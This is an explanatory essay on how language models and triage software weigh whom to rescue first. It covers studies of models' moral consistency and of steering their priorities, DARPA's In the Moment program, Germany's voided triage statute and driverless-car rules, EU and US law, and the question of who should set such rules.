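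The models, Mistral-7B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B, were all small. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on 100 moral scenarios. When Madur reworded ten of the scenarios, each model gave the same yes-or-no verdict on at least nine.

Size probably explains part of the gap, but the tests also measured different things. A model can give the same verdict twice for contradictory reasons, which Nokhiz and colleagues would count as a failure but Madur would not. Nokhiz and colleagues' rewordings also shifted the moral emphasis slightly, so some differences between answers may have been reasonable. The verdict matters most for a robot that only has to pick a swimmer, but the reasons also matter to a designer who wants to predict the robot's next choice.

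Although each model was consistent, the models often disagreed with one another. When they answered without extended reasoning, Madur's five models all agreed on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, they agreed about as often as chance would predict, partly because Madur selected those scenarios for disagreement. If a rescue service bought a model without specifying its priorities, the choice of supplier would in effect determine how the model answered the hard cases.

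### Telling a model what to value

A short instruction in the prompt can change whom a language model treats first. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop the theft. Without added instructions, the model treats the thief first because of the injuries. When prompted to give high weight to moral desert, or what people deserve, it treats the other person first.

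It is harder to make a model give a value either a lot of weight or only a little, as instructed. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 triage scenarios in which the right answer depends on how much weight a value such as fairness or utilitarianism should get. It compares immediate answers with a method that makes the model list the options and relevant facts, score them and then choose.

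| Model and method | Correct when the value should count a lot | Correct when it should count a little | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 85.5% | 14.5% | 50% |
| GPT-4, structured method | 77.7% | 55.3% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o, immediate answer | 88% | 22% | 55% |
| GPT-4o, structured method | 90.5% | 68% | 79.3% |

GPT-4 averaged 50 percent, the score a model would get with two options if it gave the same answer whichever target applied. A low setting can be reasonable, since someone who shares Taurek's view of numbers would want a robot to give utilitarianism little weight. These models are old, but the test is still good, because a model that already favors fairness will look obedient if people only ask it to be fair.

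Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, ran a similar test on newer models in July 2026. The models had to decide whether to send a patient to an emergency department. ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, had earlier caught only 48 percent of clear emergencies in a set of written cases, and the researchers wanted to know whether the missed cases came from its medical judgment or its priorities.

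They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, separately, for a recommendation. Someone who wants to minimize harm should send the patient whenever

probability of an emergency > cost of an unnecessary visit ÷ (cost of an unnecessary visit + cost of a missed emergency).

If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the threshold for recommending a visit is a 1 in 11 chance of an emergency, or about 9 percent. Comparing a model's recommendations with its own probabilities therefore shows how many times worse it implicitly treats a missed emergency than an unnecessary visit. When models were given no instructions, this ratio varied widely between them, and even between settings of the same model.

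At their high reasoning settings, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 showed good medical judgment, giving a clear emergency a higher probability than a non-emergency at least 95 percent of the time. GPT-5-mini was reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health. Telling GPT-5-mini that missed emergencies were five or ten times as bad as unnecessary referrals raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50 percent without increasing those referrals. Priorities don't fully explain the emergencies ChatGPT Health missed, since it caught fewer than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms.

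Some models followed the stated ratio much better than others. GPT-5.4 followed it closely, as did the DeepSeek models when they reasoned before answering. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted their choices in the right direction but by less than instructed, especially at extreme ratios such as 100 to 1. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely shifted theirs when reasoning was off or at its minimum. A hospital would find such a shortfall only by testing for it. The companies behind GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5 have since released newer models, which would need the same test.

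Additional training can make a model's priorities more stable than a prompt can. *Geometry of Values* (2026) found that prompts alone were unreliable on small Llama models, particularly when the language changed, and that brief training on example dilemmas worked much better. A change of language is a practical concern for a rescue robot, which might receive its orders in English and hear a victim shouting in Spanish.

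Yamin and colleagues also suggest having the language model only estimate a probability, which a separate fixed threshold then turns into a decision. The threshold is set using cases that local doctors have reviewed. It can correct for a model that consistently overstates risk, provided the model still ranks patients correctly. Their study tested decisions about one patient at a time, so it doesn't show how well models follow instructions about choosing between two people. But estimating and deciding would be separated in the same way for those choices, and this keeps the priorities in a form that an inspector can read.

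### In the Moment

In March 2022, DARPA, the agency that runs the Triage Challenge, announced the In the Moment program to develop software for triage decisions on which experts disagree. DARPA (2023) describes these as decisions with no correct answer, made under time pressure and with conflicting values. The program measures a particular medic's priorities and tries to make the software match them, rather than looking for one best set.

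Earlier studies in the program measured how much a medic cared about saving the most lives and about survivors' quality of life. The later study by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, used four other attributes:

- Merit focus is how far a medic ranks patients by their responsibility for what happened.
- Affiliation focus is how far a medic favors patients closer to their own military unit.
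- Personal safety is the priority a medic gives to their own safety when there is danger.
- Search or stay is whether a medic tends to look for more casualties or keep treating the ones already found.

*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how the earlier studies built a medic's profile. The medic fills in personality questionnaires and works through triage scenes on a computer. One scene might include a casualty who is likely to survive and another in more immediate danger. Each answer gets a score for the attribute being tested, and the scores form a distribution.

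Researchers use the whole distribution because a medic who always compromises and one who swings between extremes could both average 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An accurate profile needs about 30 to 50 answers, which is a lot to ask of a busy medic, so Cohn and colleagues used fewer and smoothed the results. They then compared the medic's distribution with the software's, using a measure that is zero when the two are identical.

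In *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the contractor Kitware describes a system it built to imitate these profiles. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and simple arithmetic then picks the option whose rating is closest to the medic's target. Suppose a medic's target for affiliation focus is 0.7, and the model rates treating a soldier from the medic's unit at 0.9 and treating a stranger at 0.1. The soldier's rating is 0.2 from the target and the stranger's is 0.6, so the software selects treating the soldier. As in Yamin and colleagues' proposal, a fixed formula determines the final choice, although here the language model's ratings already contain some moral judgment.

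### Do medics trust software that decides as they do?

Turek (2024), the program's manager, defines trust in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* as a person's willingness to hand over a decision. In a first study of 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between how closely a system matched a person and how much that person trusted it. After redesigning the scenes, they found a link for saving the most lives but not for quality of life. They found one for both only after changing how they scored the profiles and reanalyzing the same data, which is weaker evidence than a new experiment.

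McVay and colleagues then tested 64 military medical personnel, mostly combat medics. This time a closer match predicted more trust, with a correlation of 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once, so the match accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between a system steered towards their own profile and an unsteered baseline, they chose the steered one 85 percent of the time.

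The two results are compatible, because a system that is only slightly but consistently better can be preferred in most comparisons. But people may prefer one of two systems without being willing to use either, and a forced choice doesn't let them answer "neither."

Cohn and colleagues did not tell participants whether a decision-maker was human or AI. British scientists tried the program's methods on medics in October 2025 and, according to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, revealed only after the exercise that the "medic" was an AI. Hiding this is a sensible way to isolate the effect of shared priorities. But people dislike machines making moral decisions, so medics might be less willing to delegate to a decision-maker they knew was an AI.

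### Agreement and being right

Suppose two medics from the same unit face the same two casualties, a comrade from that unit and a stranger. One medic would treat the comrade first, and the other would treat the stranger first. Each gets software that matches their profile and prefers it to the baseline, but the two programs put the casualties in opposite orders. If either order is better, one medic prefers the program with the worse order, so the preference can't be evidence that the software is right.

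The program's defenders can argue that it deals with decisions that have no correct answer. This is fair when two good medics differ over whether to keep searching or stay with a patient, but less convincing for affiliation focus, because experts can disagree about a question on which some of them are wrong. The law of war accepts only medical reasons for deciding whom to treat first, so a medic who puts a comrade ahead of a worse-injured stranger has made a mistake, and software that copies the medic will repeat it.

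Making a machine match a medic's decisions also removes a useful check. If a medic and a machine each make a serious mistake in 10 percent of cases, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in only 1 percent. In the 9 percent where only the medic is wrong, the machine's disagreement gives the medic a reason to look again. The medic would probably trust a perfect copy more, but it would make the same mistakes and never prompt a second look.

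A match is still desirable because a medic can supervise software more easily when its choices are predictable, and a commander may want to extend one experienced medic's judgment to many more casualties. But trust ratings and forced choices don't measure whether more patients live or whether the priorities are defensible. Researchers would need to test those separately, for example by comparing survival in simulations and asking independent reviewers to judge the decisions.

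The program's second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity, where software must trade off keeping data secret, keeping it accurate and keeping systems running. Kitware says the aim is to delegate decisions without a human supervising each one, and gives a target of raising the preference for matched systems from 60 to 85 percent, the figure McVay and colleagues report. It may be easier in cybersecurity to tell whether matched software is also better, because defenders can often find out afterwards whether an attacker got in.

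## Who may choose the rule, and what does the law already settle?

Software that copies one medic's priorities may suit the medic, but the casualties never agreed to those priorities. Germany has argued more openly than most countries about who may set them. Its parliament, highest court and 16 state governments have all taken up the question since 2020 and still haven't settled it.

### Germany's triage statute

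When Covid-19 arrived, Germany had no law on how doctors should share out scarce intensive care beds, only recommendations from medical societies. Nine people complained to the country's highest court that the lack of a law left them unprotected from discrimination because of their disabilities. In December 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court (2021) ruled that lawmakers had to provide that protection but left them leeway in how to do so.

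The court allowed doctors to consider prognosis. According to the *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)*, from an alliance of disability organizations, other illnesses may count only if they directly affect the patient's chance of surviving intensive care. The court worried that doctors might assume, without checking, that a disabled patient has other illnesses or will recover badly. On this reasoning, a doctor could consider how well the lungs of a woman with cystic fibrosis work but could not give her lower priority for the diagnosis alone.

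Parliament responded in December 2022 by adding section 5c to the Protection Against Infection Act. The Library of Congress' *Germany*, a legal summary, gives its main terms:

- Doctors could allocate intensive care only by a patient's "current and short-term" probability of survival.
- They could not use disability, age or frailty as criteria.
- They could not take a bed or machine from one patient to give it to another.
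- Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree.
- All this applied only if a communicable disease had at least partly caused the shortage.

The last term excluded most of the emergencies that rescue robots are meant for, so the statute would have given no guidance after an earthquake or a train crash.

The statute's criterion was clear but had odd results. Of the four patients competing for a ventilator in an earlier example, Olga had the best chance of leaving hospital alive, although her cancer would almost certainly kill her within a year. The statute seems to have put her first, because it barred doctors from considering longer-term survival. It also referred to the chance of survival rather than the survival gain. Read literally, it would have put Ana, who would probably live anyway, ahead of Ben, who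 would probably die without help. Doctors could avoid that result by counting only people in immediate need of intensive care as candidates for a bed.

The ban on withdrawing care was the most disputed part of the statute. Suppose Rolf has been on a ventilator for a week and his chance of survival has fallen to 10 percent when Jutta arrives with a 70 percent chance. Each will die without the machine. If they had arrived together, doctors would have given it to Jutta under the statute. Because Rolf came first, he keeps it. Over 100 such cases, about 60 more people die than if doctors could move the machine.

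Ärztekammer Bremen (2025), the medical chamber in the state of Bremen, opposed the ban in November 2022 because it feared serious limits on what doctors could do. The Deutscher Behindertenrat wants to keep the ban for any treatment that still makes medical sense, and with good reason. Without it, a patient whose disability slows recovery would be at risk of losing treatment every time a healthier person arrived. But the ban is a blunt way to protect disabled people, because it protects whoever arrived first, disabled or not, and does nothing for a disabled patient who arrives second.

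### A ruling about competence

Fourteen specialists in emergency and intensive care medicine challenged the statute, together with the doctors' union Marburger Bund. The court decided the case on September 23, 2025, and published its decision on November 4. It held that the statute interfered with doctors' freedom to practice their profession, which includes the freedom to choose a treatment. Such interference is justified only if the law meets every constitutional requirement, and this one did not because the federal parliament had no power to pass it.

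Germany's constitution leaves lawmaking to the states unless it gives a subject to the federation. The federation may pass laws to fight communicable diseases. According to Ärztekammer Nordrhein, another medical chamber, the court thought that rules on allocating beds deal with the consequences of a pandemic and do not contain or prevent a disease. Dealing with those consequences is mainly the states' job. Two of the eight judges dissented.

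The court therefore never decided whether short-term survival was an acceptable criterion or whether lawmakers may ban the withdrawal of care. Neither doctors nor disability groups can fairly claim that it ruled in their favor on those questions. Christina Hillebrecht, president of Ärztekammer Bremen, welcomed the end of the rules but regretted that the judges had not examined their content.

The decision voids section 5c retroactively. According to Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025), a law firm's note, doctors now allocate scarce beds at their own discretion, within their duty of care. They cannot be prosecuted merely for departing from section 5c, but a doctor who follows its criterion mechanically, against good medical practice, could face criminal charges.

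### What the states have done since

The duty from 2021 still applies, but by June 2026 no German state appears to have passed a triage law. Two days after the court published its decision, the federal and state commissioners for disabled people called for uniform rules, arguing that survival must not depend on where a person lives (*Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2025). In December 2025, Wahlen asked Berlin's government for its plans (*Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*, 2025). The government replied that all 16 states should have the same rules, but gave no draft or timetable.

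In January 2026 the Christian Democrats in Bremen's parliament proposed a state law, with an interim rule to apply until the states agreed on common standards. According to their motion, Bremische Bürgerschaft's *Menschenwürde garantieren* (2026), about 100,000 people in the state, roughly 15 percent of its population, have recognized disabilities.

In the most recent joint step, the conference of state health ministers (Gesundheitsministerkonferenz, 2026) agreed in June, with no votes against, that a statute must protect disabled people and give doctors legal certainty. It then commissioned a legal opinion on whether the states' options are compatible with constitutional rights or whether a federal law is needed after all. The opinion is also meant to identify the minimum a law must cover and suggest wording.

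The court had just told the federation that it lacked the power, but the Library of Congress notes that the court mentioned one federal route, regulating the contracts between doctors and patients through equal-treatment law. The states also face a difficulty, because hospitals transfer patients across state borders when beds run short. Under 16 different laws, a transfer could change a patient's place in the queue.

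People who agree on a criterion may still disagree about the rule. The Deutscher Behindertenrat accepts short-term survival as the only criterion, but it objects to comparing the chances of people who all have a real prospect of surviving, because it sees a particular danger of discrimination there. On this view, the criterion can be used to determine who qualifies, but not to rank those who do.

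Applied to the film, section 5c would have favored Spooner, because his chance was 45 percent and Sarah's age could not count. Under the alliance's version, if 11 percent is a real prospect, prognosis gives no reason to choose between them, and the alliance doesn't name another criterion. With a coin toss, expected lives saved in that accident fall from 0.45 to 0.28. The alliance can argue that keeping doctors' assumptions about disability out of the choice justifies this loss, but it has to defend that claim.

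### What a car may count

Germany has a binding national rule for driverless cars. It began with the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a 14-member body that the federal transport ministry appointed and that reported in June 2017. The commission strictly prohibited distinguishing between victims of an unavoidable accident by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, although it thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It added that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

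Parliament put part of this into the Road Traffic Act in 2021. Under section 1e, a car with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system that is designed to prevent and reduce harm and gives human life the highest priority. If the system can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The section does not mention the number of people at risk.

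The car rule and the void triage rule agree on age and disability but treat prognosis and numbers differently.

| | Section 5c, for intensive care | Rules for automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Age and disability | Excluded as criteria | Excluded |
| Prognosis | The only criterion allowed | No explicit role, and the commission barred using physical constitution |
| Numbers | Not a criterion, and the ban on withdrawing care could cost lives | The commission barred offsetting victims but might accept a general design that injures fewer people |
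| Legal force today | None | Section 1e is binding, the commission's report is not |

The commission's two statements about numbers can fit together. Making a car brake earlier everywhere lowers the risk for nearly everyone and sacrifices no one in particular, whereas making it swerve into one pedestrian to spare five means killing a particular person. Some designs fall between these cases, such as the earlier example of a driverless car that moved over towards a lone driver, which caused fewer deaths overall but killed more lone drivers. It is unclear whether that is a general reduction in harm or an offsetting of victims, and manufacturers have to design for this case every day.

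Germany's reluctance to count lives has a constitutional background. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked plane to protect people on the ground, holding that the state may not kill innocent passengers even if they have little time left to live. That decision concerns killing, so it doesn't forbid a lifeboat crew from heading for the larger group. A rescue robot's choice is much more like the lifeboat crew's than the fighter pilot's, and its designers would be wrong to adopt the ban on offsetting victims just because it was written for machines.

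A ban on counting physical constitution also has different effects in crashes and in hospitals. In a crash, survival maximization protects the frailer of two people, who gains more from being spared, like the cyclist without a helmet, and the ban removes that advantage. In a hospital, a frail patient would often lose the ventilator under survival maximization, so the ban would help. Lawmakers who want to protect frail people therefore can't copy the wording from one law into the other.

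The car rule survives partly because Germany's constitution gives the federation power over road traffic, whereas its power over disease did not cover the allocation of beds. Germany therefore has a national rule for crashes that few cars will ever face, but none for a shortage of ventilators, which doctors prepared for in 2020.

### European and American law on triage systems

The EU's AI Act covers part of the gap, but it regulates how a system works rather than whom it puts first. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating emergency calls, setting priorities for dispatching police, firefighters or ambulances, and sorting emergency patients. Providers will have to manage risks, check their data, keep records and design the system so that a person can oversee and override it. Public bodies will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use such a system. These duties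 were due to start in August 2026, but the amendment described in The National Law Review delayed them for the listed uses until December 2, 2027.

A company could meet all these duties with a system that puts the sickest first or with one that maximizes survival. The assessment of fundamental rights might expose a rule that disadvantages disabled people, but the Act contains no order of priority to compare it with. The Act also excludes systems built only for military purposes, including battlefield triage software. A robot lifeguard may not count as a system for sorting emergency patients, because it chooses between swimmers before any of them has become a patient.

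American federal law puts more limits on the content of a triage rule. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbids disability discrimination in programs that receive federal money, including nearly every hospital. During the pandemic, the civil rights office at the Department of Health and Human Services used it to resolve complaints against states' crisis plans. Alabama dropped an old plan that allegedly let hospitals deny ventilators to people with profound intellectual disabilities. Utah stopped using long-term life expectancy as a factor.

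In 2024 HHS issued a more specific regulation under section 504. Hospitals may not refuse or limit treatment because of stereotypes about a disability, or because they think a disabled person's life is worth less. They also may not deny treatment using a measure that discounts extra years of life because of a disability. In the four-patient example, Sam ranked ahead of Ruth in QALYs only because a year of blindness counted as half a year. An American hospital that used QALYs to deny Ruth the ventilator would be breaking this rule, but it could still compare the two patients' individual chances of surviving. Texas and 16 other states sued in September 2024 to overturn the regulation, but section 504 itself has applied to hospitals for decades.

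A separate HHS rule from 2024 required hospitals, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the tools that support their clinical decisions use race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. The rule covers paper flowcharts as well as algorithms. Such a search could miss the problem with SOFA, which does not include race but misjudged Black patients' risk.

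The German and American rules both let doctors consider near-term survival if they assess each patient individually, but they differ in how a patient can enforce this. American advocates could challenge Alabama's plan before anyone lost a ventilator because the state had written it down. Nobody can bring that kind of complaint against a doctor's private judgment before the doctor has made it.

### Who should decide

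The law leaves much undecided, so someone still has to choose the rule. Seven candidates for making that choice have received serious consideration. The ratings here are judgments, and several depend on how a country organizes the decision.

| Who decides | Legitimacy | Expertise | Protection of minorities | Consistency | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Strong | Must borrow it | Good if courts enforce rights | Good within its territory | Elections and courts |
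| Medical body | Limited | Strong on prognosis | Depends on who sits on it | Good | Fair if it publishes its results |
| Individual clinician | Limited | Strong on the patient | Poor, since bias is hard to see | Poor | Only afterwards |
| Manufacturer | Poor | Strong on the machine | Poor | Good within one product | Liability in court |
| Owner | Only over the owner's own claims | Usually poor | Poor | Poor | Varies |
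| Aggregated public vote | Moderate | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Deliberative forum | Moderate | Fair after briefing | Depends on who attends | Fair | Poor unless someone must respond |

Individual clinicians need some discretion because they can see the patient and no statute can anticipate every combination of injuries. Landesärztekammer Hessen, the medical chamber in the state of Hesse, regards the freedom to decide whether and how to treat as the core of a doctor's professional freedom. But seeing the patient helps a doctor judge prognosis, not decide whether a child's life should count for more. If one doctor favors the young and the next favors the best odds, a patient's survival can depend on which doctor is on duty.

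The argument also does not transfer to a machine. The court protected doctors' occupational freedom, which a robot does not have. A robot working alone follows a rule that someone wrote months earlier, far from the patient, so the main reason for trusting the person at the bedside does not apply.

Medical bodies can apply one rule across many hospitals, and they know what predicts survival. The Deutscher Behindertenrat objects that protecting people against discrimination is not a medical skill. It wants lawmakers to set the limits and disability organizations to have at least as much say in them as medical societies. It seems right about the limits. Doctors know better than lawmakers whether a lung condition lowers the chance of surviving pneumonia, but they are not trained to judge how much priority a disabled patient should lose because of it.

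The UK's liver scheme is a good test of government by experts because it has run for so long. NHS Blood and Transplant's Liver Advisory Group, made up largely of transplant specialists, develops the policy, and a committee acting for the agency's board approves it. Because the agency publishes the rules and the results, outside doctors could find the error in the score that made cancer look protective. The agency corrected it in October 2022, more than four years after the scheme began.

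Its record on values is weaker. In the earlier example, the five-year limit decided whether Arthur or Zoe got the liver, though it looked like a technical choice, and it stayed despite a patient group's warning. Experts can make a choice about fairness without presenting it as one, and then nobody outside the group knows there was anything to debate. It would have helped to require the agency to state in plain words which patients each technical choice favored.

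Manufacturers know how their machines fail, and a company can apply one rule to every unit it sells. But manufacturers also need to please customers, so a company that lets the market choose the rule will tend to favor whoever pays. Courts can make the company pay damages after an accident, but a lawsuit is a poor way to work out what the rule should have been.

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, explore letting the user choose, with a dial that runs from altruistic to egoistic. But an owner has authority only over their own claim to rescue. Spooner could give up his place for Sarah, and a passenger could tell a car to protect pedestrians first, but neither would have the authority to rank two strangers. Taurek's argument that David may use his own drug to save himself might let a yacht owner keep a private rescue robot for the family. It doesn't apply to a town that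 buys a robot for a public beach, because the town holds it on behalf of all the swimmers.

### Votes and discussions

If the public owns the machine, the public could vote on the rule. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a voting system from the answers of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. They fitted a model to each visitor's choices and averaged the models. For a new dilemma, the system predicts how the voters would rank the options and chooses one based on that prediction. Unlike a parliament, it can immediately decide a case nobody has voted on.

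They also proved that, under their model, many standard voting methods would pick the same winner. This addresses a familiar problem in voting theory, that the result can depend on the counting method. But it doesn't show that the right people voted or that they answered the right question. The voters were website visitors who chose to take part, and they were playing with the site rather than making a law.

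Averaging can also turn a minority's prejudice into the rule for everyone. Suppose 70 of 100 voters think a patient's job should never matter and 30 would save a nurse before an unemployed person. If each of the 70 gives being a nurse a weight of 0 and each of the 30 gives it a weight of 1, the average is 0.3. A machine that follows the average will always choose the nurse when the two patients are otherwise alike. In a vote on whether jobs should count at all, the 70 would have won. Bigman and Gray found something similar when they let people choose equal treatment.

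Letting people vote on the principle would fix that case, but not one in which most voters do want to put a minority last. The German court's 2021 ruling is meant for the second case. A disabled person's right to equal protection does not depend on how many people support it, so any vote has to stay within limits that a court can enforce.

Maryland held discussions instead. *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Daugherty Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2018) describes 15 half-day forums at which 324 people discussed six principles for allocating ventilators. Some forums were only for the general public and others only for health and disaster professionals, which kept doctors from dominating the discussion. Participants answered a survey before and after.

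They wanted both short-term and long-term survival to count, but not to be the only considerations. They disagreed most clearly with existing expert recommendations about taking a ventilator away from someone already using it, the question that later divided Germany. A discussion can show why people disliked the idea, whereas an average of survey answers would have shown only that they did. The reasons matter because someone who fears a wrong prognosis might accept withdrawal after a second opinion, while someone who regards it as killing would not.

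Still, 324 people can't bind a state of six million, and those who give up half a day to discuss ventilators may differ from those who don't. A small minority may have no members present unless the organizers reserve places for them. Forums therefore work best as advice that a legislature has to answer in public. Maryland's guidance drew on the discussions, but the state had no obligation to use them.

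Legislatures have the strongest claim to set the main terms: what the machine should aim for and which traits it must ignore. This is because they represent the people who may need rescuing, and voters can remove them. But they avoid the subject. German lawmakers acted only after a court order, and Britain's health service went through the first wave of Covid-19 with no official rule. A deadline would help, as would a temporary rule that applies until the legislature passes its own.

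The other candidates can then do what they are good at. Medical experts can estimate survival and report how often those estimates are wrong. The manufacturer can show that the machine follows the rule, and its owner can decide where to station it. Clinicians at the scene can override it when they see something it has missed, provided they record the reason.

A company that sells a rescue robot in Germany today has no triage statute to follow. Waiting for one would not make the robot neutral, because even heading for the nearest swimmer is a rule. The company should publish its rule in plain language and have the fire service or town that buys the robot openly adopt it before the first rescue. An elected council is a modest substitute for a parliament, but residents can question it, and disabled residents can take it to court.
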